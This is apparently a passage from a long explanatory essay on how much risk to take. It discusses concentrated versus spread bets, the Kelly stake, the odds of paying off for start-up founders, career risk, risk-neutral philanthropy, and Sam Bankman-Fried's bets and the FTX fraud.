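Milojević and Sudakov (2026), in *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean*, conjecture that if p is at most ⅓, every way of dividing the money has at least probability p of reaching the average return. An investor who puts it all into a single start-up reaches the average with probability exactly p, so that would be the worst choice for this target, as it is in the $10 million column. They had shown that their conjecture holds for p up to ¼ if a 1988 conjecture about sums of numbers is true, and Fan and Chen (2026) proved the 1988 conjecture in *A proof of the Manickam-Miklós-Singhi conjecture*. Above ⅓ the claim is usually false. If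 p is 0.4, for example, an investor with three equal stakes reaches the average only 35.2% of the time.

The other problem, which Stephen Samuels posed in the 1960s, lets the players choose their odds. Suppose three siblings have $1,000 each, and each can make one fair bet of any kind without knowing how the others did. If they need $4,000 in total, each should try to turn $1,000 into $4,000, which gives them a 57.8% chance, compared with 75% if they could pool their money in one bet. If they need only $3,100, two should keep their money and the third should try to turn $1,000 into $1,100, which works 90.9% of the time. Ling (2026), in *On Samuels' Conjecture*, proves that the best plan always has this form: some of the players with the smallest sums, possibly none, keep their money, and each of the others makes a bet large enough to reach the goal even if it is the only one that wins.

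*Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) reports simulations in which, as with real start-ups, returns vary from company to company. The chance of multiplying a fund by five or ten was about the same for portfolios of different sizes. When no investment could return more than 50 times the money, the chance of doubling the fund rose until the portfolio had about 40 companies and then fell, probably because the cap lowered the average return and larger portfolios tend to land closer to the average. With a higher cap, larger portfolios again had the better chance of doubling the fund. An investor aiming for a particular multiple therefore needs some idea of how large the largest successes can be before deciding how many companies to back.

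### How far away the bar is

An investor or a research team can sometimes choose between improving its average result and making its results more variable. In *Another take on high variance strategies*, MacIver works out which is better when all that matters is clearing a fixed bar, as in an election. If results have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bar is t, the chance of clearing it depends on (t − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the bar. When t is greater than μ + σ, a small increase in σ reduces this number more than an equal increase in μ does. Someone whose mean is more than one standard deviation below the bar therefore gains more from extra variance, and someone closer gains more from a higher mean. If the mean is already above the bar, reducing the variance improves the chance of clearing it.

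Suppose a student needs 70 points to pass an exam, and her scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60. If her standard deviation is 5, she passes 2.3% of the time. Raising her average by one point increases this to 3.6%, while raising her standard deviation by one point increases it to 4.8%. If her standard deviation is 15, she passes 25.2% of the time, and the same two changes increase this to 27.4% and 26.6%, respectively.

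In MacIver's earlier model, where only the best result counted, variance became more valuable as more people tried. With a fixed bar, the number of people doesn't affect the choice. (His formula gives the chance that everyone clears the bar, not that at least one person does, but both chances depend on the same distance, so his conclusion holds.) But the rule compares equal small changes, and in practice a point of variance may be much easier or much harder to gain than a point of average.

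### Ventures that can't be divided

The investor in the start-up problem can halve her stake without changing a company's chance of success, but halving a project's funding often lowers its chance. Half the money for a bridge, for example, doesn't produce a bridge anyone can use. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of working with full funding. Two independent half-funded versions, each with a chance h of working, have a 1 − (1 − h)² chance that at least one works, which is above 30% only if h is above 16.3%. If h is 5%, the chance that at least one works is less than 10%. For unlikely projects, dividing the money improves the chance of at least one success roughly when a half-funded project has more than half the chance of a fully funded one.

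The rocket company SpaceX needed a large stake because it had to develop an engine, a rocket and a launch site before it could try to reach orbit even once. Elon Musk founded it in 2002 and put in about $100 million of his own money. But the stake paid for several attempts with its first rocket, Falcon 1, and the engineers changed the rocket after each failure.

| Launch | Result | What SpaceX changed afterwards |
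|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | A fuel leak caused a fire, and the engine stopped after about half a minute | Replaced the type of nut that had corroded and leaked |
| March 2007 | The rocket reached space, but sloshing propellant made the upper stage lose control | Added baffles to the tank to damp the sloshing |
| August 2008 | The lower stage hit the upper stage after they separated | Lengthened the wait between engine shutdown and separation |
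| September 2008 | The rocket reached orbit | |

The third failure shows why SpaceX needed real launches. Its new engine kept pushing slightly after shutdown, but the push was too weak to detect in ground tests because of the surrounding air pressure. Spending more on sea-level tests of that engine would probably not have revealed the fault. Progress was also uneven, since the engine change made the third flight end sooner than the second.

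Learning between launches can make several attempts much better than one. Suppose a budget pays for three launches, whose chances of success rise from 10% to 25% to 40% as the engineers fix faults. The chance that at least one succeeds is 59.5%. If the engineers learned nothing and each launch had a 10% chance, it would be 27.1%. Spending the whole budget on a single launch would be better only if the extra care raised its chance of success above about 60%.

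Musk has said that he had set aside enough money for three launches and that a fourth failure would have finished the company. By then he was in nearly the same position as the gambler in the casino. A rocket company that had never reached orbit would have been worth little, so there was not much point in holding money back. The money at stake wasn't all his. NASA had agreed in 2006 to help pay for a larger rocket, and in August 2008 SpaceX announced a $20 million investment from Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm.

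The four results alone don't prove that SpaceX learned. If every launch had a 25% chance of success, without any learning, the first success would come on the fourth launch 10.5% of the time, about as often as on any nearby launch. The engineering record is better evidence, because the engineers identified a cause for each failure and changed the part responsible. Later flights also suggest learning, since Falcon 1 reached orbit again in 2009 and its successor, Falcon 9, did so on its first launch in 2010. If three failures and three successes came in random order, the failures would all come first only one time in twenty, though this calculation treats Falcon 9 as if it were the same rocket as Falcon 1.

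SpaceX's success shows that a private company could reach orbit on a budget of this size, which many people had doubted, and that it could find faults by flying and fix them within weeks. It doesn't show how likely success was when the company started in 2002. The banker Andrew Beal also paid for a private rocket company, Beal Aerospace, which closed in 2000 without launching anything into orbit. If ten such founders each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded, and survivorship bias would make that founder's bet look wiser than it was.

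## How much risk should the person who bears it take?

A gambler who needs $10,000 by morning is right to play boldly, because any smaller sum is worthless to her. Most people can use whatever money they have left after a loss and will have other chances to bet it, so they have to decide how much to risk each time.

### The Kelly stake

Suppose a gambler has $1,000 and can bet as often as she likes on a coin that lands her way 55% of the time. She wins or loses the amount she stakes. She gains an average of 10 cents per dollar bet, so she would maximise her expected wealth by staking everything every time. After 100 bets, her expected wealth would be about $13.8 million. But she would have nothing unless she won all 100, which has a chance of about one in a hundred trillion trillion.

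In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out which stake makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler bets a share f of her wealth, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + bf, where b is the profit on each dollar staked, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If p is her chance of winning, her long-run growth rate per bet is

p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f = p − (1 − p)/b. This share is the *Kelly stake*. Here b is 1, so she should bet 0.55 − 0.45, or 10% of her wealth.

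| Share staked each time | Average wealth after 100 bets | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,647 | $1,455 | 76% |
| 10% | $2,705 | $1,650 | 69% |
| 20% | $7,245 | $986 | 46% |
| 50% | $131,501 | $0.14 | 4% |

If she stakes 20% of her money on each bet, its growth rate is almost exactly zero. Staking half adds 5% to her expected wealth with every bet, but one win and one loss leave her with 75% of what she had (1.5 × 0.5). She would have to win about 63% of her bets to stay level. The average of $131,501 comes from the few gamblers who win far more than 55 times.

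Long shots call for much smaller stakes. Suppose a bet returns 100 times the stake with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing, so that it doubles the stake on average. The profit b is 99 times the stake, so the Kelly stake is 0.02 − 0.98/99, or about 1% of her wealth. Her long-run growth falls to zero at a stake of about 2.5%. If she keeps staking 10%, her wealth will shrink by about 5% per bet in the long run.

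She does much better if she can find many long shots to bet on at once. If she puts 1% of her wealth into each of 50 independent ones, she ends the round with 1.5 times her money on average and has a 36% chance of losing half her wealth. If she puts the same 50% into a single long shot, the average is the same, but she has a 98% chance of losing half her wealth. If she repeats the 50 small bets every round, her wealth grows by about 19% a round, compared with 0.4% for one long shot at the Kelly stake.

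All this assumes that she knows the odds. If she thinks her chance of winning each toss is 60%, she will stake 20%, and if the true chance is 55%, her wealth will not grow. For this reason, many people who use the rule stake only half the amount it gives. Here that is 10%, the best stake if the true chance is 55%. If the chance were 60%, staking 10% would still keep about 75% of the growth. Errors are worse when success is unlikely. If the chance of success is 1% rather than 2%, she has no advantage and should not bet, but she would need hundreds of bets to tell the difference.

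The economist Paul Samuelson disputed the rule for years, once in a 1979 article written almost entirely in words of one syllable. He accepted that, given enough bets, people who use the Kelly stake will almost certainly end up ahead of those who use a different one. But he objected that this ignores how much people win or lose in the few cases where they don't, which matter more to some people than to others.

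Economists describe the difference with a *coefficient of relative risk aversion*. Someone with a coefficient of 0 cares only about her expected wealth and would stake everything on the coin. At 1, halving her wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps, and she bets the Kelly stake. At 2, she stakes about 5%, and she would refuse an even chance of losing half her wealth no matter how much she could win. Samuelson argued that none of these people is making a mistake, and that the cautious one has no reason to raise her stake just because she plans to bet many times.

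He was right about that, so the Kelly stake is more useful as a ceiling than as a target for everyone. Betting more makes sense only for someone with a coefficient below 1, who would accept a high chance of ending up poor in return for a small chance of great wealth. Few people would accept that trade with money they mean to live on.

### Founders can't spread their bets

A founder usually puts several years and much of her savings into one company, while the fund that backs her holds dozens. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, studied founders with venture capital over about 20 years. These founders received an average of $5.8 million when their companies went public or were acquired, on top of a salary below what they could have earned elsewhere. Almost three quarters received nothing beyond their salary, and a few received more than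 a billion dollars. Hall and Woodward calculated that someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 should value this gamble at only slightly more than a safe job.

Newer figures are worse for founders. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 157,669 American start-ups and 248,454 founders from 1987 to 2025, and estimates that 88% of founders receive nothing. In 81% of cases, the company fails or is sold for so little that investors take all the proceeds. Even when there is money for the founders, each has a 39% chance of having left without any shares. The average payoff is $5.6 million after tax, but the top 1% of founders receive 79% of the total. Among the 12% who receive anything, the median is $4.8 million.

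Azevedo and colleagues multiply the average payoff by its 6.2% chance of arriving in any given year, which gives about $350,000 per year of work. They then ask how large a pay cut someone with $246,000 in savings, typical for a young professional, should accept to become a founder.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | Salary after tax of $51,000 | Salary of $115,000 | Salary of $246,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
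| 0 | $350,095 | $350,095 | $350,095 |
| 0.9 | $17,911 | $28,197 | $42,313 |
| 2 | $5,351 | $10,110 | $17,547 |

Someone on the middle salary with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.9, slightly bolder than a Kelly bettor, should therefore value the shares at about 8% of their average worth. That average is uncertain because the largest payoffs follow a Pareto distribution with an index of about 1.0, so it depends largely on a few fortunes. The 88% may be slightly too high because Azevedo and colleagues assume that founders who left early got nothing. Some had sold their shares privately, and all five Facebook founders became rich although most left before it went public.

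The two studies differ partly because failures went unseen. For companies founded between 1987 and 2008, the years the older study covers, the newer data include 34,356 companies, while the older data include about 22,000. The yearly value of a founder's shares is $708,000 in the newer data, while Hall and Woodward's results imply about $2.4 million. Azevedo and colleagues think the older database missed many companies that did badly.

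Founders and investors can therefore disagree about the same decision without either being wrong. Suppose a founder owns 20% of a company, a fund owns 30%, and a buyer offers $30 million for the whole company. If they refuse, the company has a 5% chance of being worth $1 billion and will otherwise fail. The fund would get $9 million from selling and $15 million on average from refusing, so a fund that earns most of its returns from a few companies should refuse. The founder would get $6 million from selling and $10 million on average from refusing. But if she has $250,000 in savings and a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, a 5% chance of $200 million is worth only about $99,000 to her, and she should sell. Investors sometimes let founders sell a few shares early, partly to make them more willing to carry on.

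### Going back to a job

A founder who can return to paid work risks less than the payoff figures suggest. Earlier studies found that entrepreneurs earn less than similar employees and bear more risk. In *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, Manso (2016) argues that these studies missed the value of being able to abandon an idea after trying it.

Suppose someone earning $60,000 a year tries running a business for two years, earning $20,000 a year less. There is a 30% chance that the business will then pay her $30,000 a year more than her job for the next 18 years. If it won't, she goes back to her old salary. Over the 20 years, she gains $122,000 on average compared with staying in her job. If she had to keep the business even when it did badly, and went on earning $20,000 a year less, she would lose $130,000 on average.

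Manso tested the idea on an American survey that has followed the same people since 1979. According to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?*, almost 52% of the attempts at entrepreneurship by the 5,415 people in his sample lasted less than two years. Fortune (2016) reports that the typical person earned less as an entrepreneur than they could have at a larger company. But CEO Blog Nation quotes Manso's conclusion that people who gave up within two years went on to earn about as much as similar people who had never tried, and that entrepreneurs overall earned about 10% more over their lifetimes.

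Most of these people were ordinary self-employed workers, not founders with venture capital, and those who tried may have differed from the others in ways the survey did not record. Studies from other countries have also found that people earn less after returning to paid work. *The long-term consequences of entrepreneurship* (Mahieu, Melillo and Thompson, 2022) compared 16,542 Belgians who had returned to paid work for a new employer with similar people who had never left. The former entrepreneurs earned 27% less, and the gap was almost the same five years later.

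About 60% of that gap came from shorter hours, which Mahieu and colleagues think the former entrepreneurs chose. The other 40% came from lower hourly pay, which they attribute to employers' doubts about people whose businesses had failed. SKEMA Business School's *Experimenting with a career as an entrepreneur can cost you money* adds that people who gave up within one or two years lost about 10% of their wage, whereas Manso found no loss for them. In the example above, an 11% lower salary after a failure would cut the average gain from $122,000 to about $39,000. A 27% lower salary would turn the gain into a loss of about $82,000, though she would have more free time in return for part of it.

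How much people lose also depends on the career they leave. Gyetvai and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Human Capital Specificity in Entrepreneurship*, followed Portuguese workers who had started firms with employees and later returned to a job. Those with relatively low wages before they left earned 7.7% more on average than similar people who had stayed, while those with relatively high wages earned 6.1% less. Running a business teaches some skills that employers value, but someone with a fast-rising salary misses more wage growth while away.

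Potential founders seem to consider the risk to their careers. Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2022), in *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, studied a Canadian reform that gave mothers who gave birth after a certain date the right to return to their jobs after a year's leave. The longer leave raised the share who became entrepreneurs by 1.9 percentage points. Mothers who gave birth before and after the date should have been much alike, so this is good evidence that having a guaranteed job to return to makes people more willing to try starting a business, at least in this group.

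### Whether people are too cautious

It is hard to test whether people take too few risks, because those who make big changes differ from those who don't. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) avoids this problem by using coin tosses. In January 2013 the economist Steven Levitt opened a website for people who couldn't make up their minds. Visitors chose a question, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or get a tattoo, and were told either to make the change or to leave things alone for at least two months, depending on a simulated coin toss. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. He analysed 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 893 about starting a business.

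People on the important questions were about 11 percentage points more likely to make a change if the coin told them to. After two months, happiness did not clearly differ between people told to change and people told not to. After six months, Levitt's estimates imply, those told to change were about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale. If the whole difference came from the roughly 11% who acted differently because of the coin, they gained an average of 0.24/0.112, or about 2.15 points, with a standard error of 0.65. People who are truly undecided should gain nothing on average by changing, so Levitt concludes that they tend to stay put for too long.

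Dividing by the small change in behaviour that the coin caused magnifies any error, so the results for single questions are unreliable. For moving house, the coin changed behaviour by only 0.4 percentage points in the first two months, and the same division gives a gain of 56 points on the ten-point scale. The famous result that quitting a job raises happiness by 5.2 points has a standard error of 2.3, and the coin shifted that decision by only 7 points. For starting a business, the estimate is 5.3 points with a standard error of 5.7, because only 196 people answered the six-month survey. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence on whether undecided people should become founders.

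The participants were mostly fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and many did not answer the later surveys. Those who had followed the coin toss were more likely to answer, though Levitt found no sign that this had exaggerated the effect on happiness. The published paper, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2021), reports that people whose coin toss came up for making a change were also more satisfied with their decisions.

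In *Randomised experiment*, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours points out that most of the benefit seemed to go to people earning over $50,000 a year, who can better cope if a change goes wrong. Their estimated gain was 3.1 points, compared with 0.6 for people earning less. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The charity also notes that Levitt did not measure how the changes affected partners, children and colleagues.

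The strongest results in Levitt's experiment concern leaving a job or a partner, which is not always riskier than staying. Someone who quits a job she dislikes may be cutting her losses, like an investor who funds a company in stages and stops when a test goes badly. The experiment therefore supports stopping sooner at least as much as it supports taking more risk.

Employees have a further reason for caution. In *Misbehaving* (2015), the economist Richard Thaler describes asking 23 executives of one company whether they would take on a project with an even chance of making $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three would. The chief executive wanted all 23 projects. If they were independent, the company would make $11.5 million on average and have less than a 5% chance of losing money. But refusing was sensible for each manager, who expected a modest reward for a success and perhaps to be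 fired for a failure. John Maynard Keynes saw the same thing among investors, writing in 1936 that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally."

The chief executive could fix much of this by judging managers on what they knew when they decided, and on all their projects together. He would still need to check the odds, because managers who know nobody will blame them have less reason to be honest about a bad project. People tend to take too much risk when they keep the gains and others bear the losses, and too little when they take the blame without sharing the gains.

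### When other people get the gains

Someone who spends money on herself values each extra million less than the last. A donor has less reason to, because the thousandth child she saves from malaria matters as much as the first. If a cause already has $1 billion, and the good it does grows with the logarithm of its budget, a donor's second million does 99.9% as much good as her first. She should therefore be almost neutral about risk, and prefer a 1% chance of helping a million people to the certainty of helping a thousand.

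Open Philanthropy, a foundation now named Coefficient Giving, called this approach *hits-based giving*. It expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. Supporters point out that the Rockefeller Foundation funded the plant scientist Norman Borlaug, whose high-yielding wheat helped prevent famine, and that Katharine McCormick paid for most of the early research on the contraceptive pill. Donors who can tolerate failure may also find good projects that cautious donors have left unfunded.

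These examples are successes picked in hindsight, so they can't show how often such grants work. In 2018 the research group Rethink Priorities compared developing seven vaccines with giving the money to a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. Three vaccines looked better than the nets, and four looked considerably worse. On cautious assumptions, the better ones did roughly twice as much good as the nets, and only the complete eradication of smallpox did thirty times as much. A donor with a proven alternative as good as bed nets needs very large successes to do better.

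The case for risk neutrality also weakens when bets are correlated. If a hundred donors each back a different project with an independent 10% chance of success, the projects will almost certainly not all fail. If all the projects rest on one theory that has a 10% chance of being right, there is a 90% chance that they all fail. The average number of successes is the same, but if the money runs out, the people working on the cause can't learn from the failure or try something else. Individual donors can overlook this risk because each gives only a small share of the money.

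Donors can also do harm. A badly run campaign can discredit a cause, and a medical project can hurt patients, so a failed grant can be worth less than zero. A funder may overlook this by thinking like a company's shareholders, who can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of doing good worth 100, a 5% chance of doing harm worth 80, and otherwise no effect. Its average value is 1, but a funder who counts every failure as zero will value it at 5.

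Harm becomes more likely when many people can each act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 article. Suppose a project has a true value of −1, and five funders independently estimate that value with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project beneficial. If any one of them can go ahead, the chance that somebody does is 58%, because the most optimistic funder decides for everyone. If a majority must agree, the chance falls to 3%.

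Giving everyone a veto can block good projects. If the project would do good worth 1, the most pessimistic of the five would block it 58% of the time. Google would have got no money if every investor had needed to agree. This is a strong argument against vetoes when only the backers can lose, since a lone optimist who is wrong about a search engine wastes her own money. When a mistake would harm other people, a funder who finds that everyone else has declined should ask what they know before she goes ahead.

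### Sam Bankman-Fried's bets

Sam Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and a cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, in 2019, and said he meant to give away almost all his money. In a Twitter thread in December 2020, he considered a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. For someone with $100,000, the Kelly stake is about $10,000. Bankman-Fried wrote that he would probably bet about $50,000, because the value of money to him rose almost in proportion to the amount.

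In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried accepted, with some caveats, and was willing to keep playing. Ten rounds would raise the expected value by 22% and leave about a 1 in 840 chance that anything survived.

Meanwhile Alameda was using billions of dollars that customers had deposited with FTX to repay its own lenders, make investments and fund political donations. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing, and FTX filed for bankruptcy. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he had said he would be happy to toss a coin that could destroy the world, as long as the other outcome made the world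 more than twice as good.

His argument was weak even if we consider only his own fortune. Each extra dollar does nearly as much good as the last when a donor gives little compared with her cause's budget, but he had more than $20 billion. Suppose his causes had $20 billion from everyone else, and their value again grew with the logarithm of their budget. His second $20 billion would be worth 58% as much as his first, so he should bet the first $20 billion on double or nothing only if his chance of winning was above 63%.

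Bankman-Fried's bets were also correlated, since FTX, Alameda and many of their investments depended on cryptocurrency prices. The charities he supported depended on those prices too, and they lost their expected grants at the same time. Above all, he left the customers out of the calculation. They had deposited money to trade with and had not agreed to lend it to Alameda.

Bankman-Fried said that he had made bad mistakes but had not meant to steal. One case can't show that believing in risk neutrality leads to fraud, and plenty of people commit fraud without any theory of probability. But someone who will accept a bet of any size if its average return is positive has no reason to stop, and will almost certainly lose everything if the bets continue.

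The bankruptcy administrators later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts were worth in dollars in November 2022, with interest. But the customers had waited more than two years and missed a large rise in cryptocurrency prices. Some people take the repayment as a sign that the gamble was not so bad. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, compared that argument to a thief asking for a shorter sentence because he bet his loot in Las Vegas, won, and can pay it back.

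### When unusual risk is defensible

Taking more risk than usual is easiest to defend when the loss has a limit that the person can survive. A founder who spends two years and a third of her savings on a company can start again if it fails, especially if an employer would rehire her. Borrowing can remove that limit. An investor who puts $100 of her own money and $300 of borrowed money into shares loses all of her own money if the shares fall by 25%, and any further fall costs the lender or leaves her in debt.

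She also needs a real advantage, and better evidence for it than her own confidence. If the gambler's coin is fair but she thinks it favours her 55% of the time, the 10% stake loses her about half a percent of her money per bet, as much as it would have gained if she were right. A small test or a log of earlier attempts, including the failures, would help her find out whether her advantage is real.

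Averages are a better guide when the attempts are repeatable and independent. If a founder had a 12% chance of a payoff from each company and could start five in her career, she would have a 47% chance of at least one payoff. An investor with a hundred companies can expect about 19 of them to pay something to at least one founder. Someone with only one try may still be right to take it, but she should judge it by how she would live with failure, which is the most likely result.

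Finally, the people who would bear the losses should know about the risk and agree to it. Investors in a venture fund have agreed to lose money on most of its companies. A founder's husband may not have agreed to mortgage the house, and FTX's customers had not agreed to risk their money. A bigger advantage can make up for having fewer attempts, but not for missing consent, because someone else loses the money if the person taking the risk has misjudged the odds.
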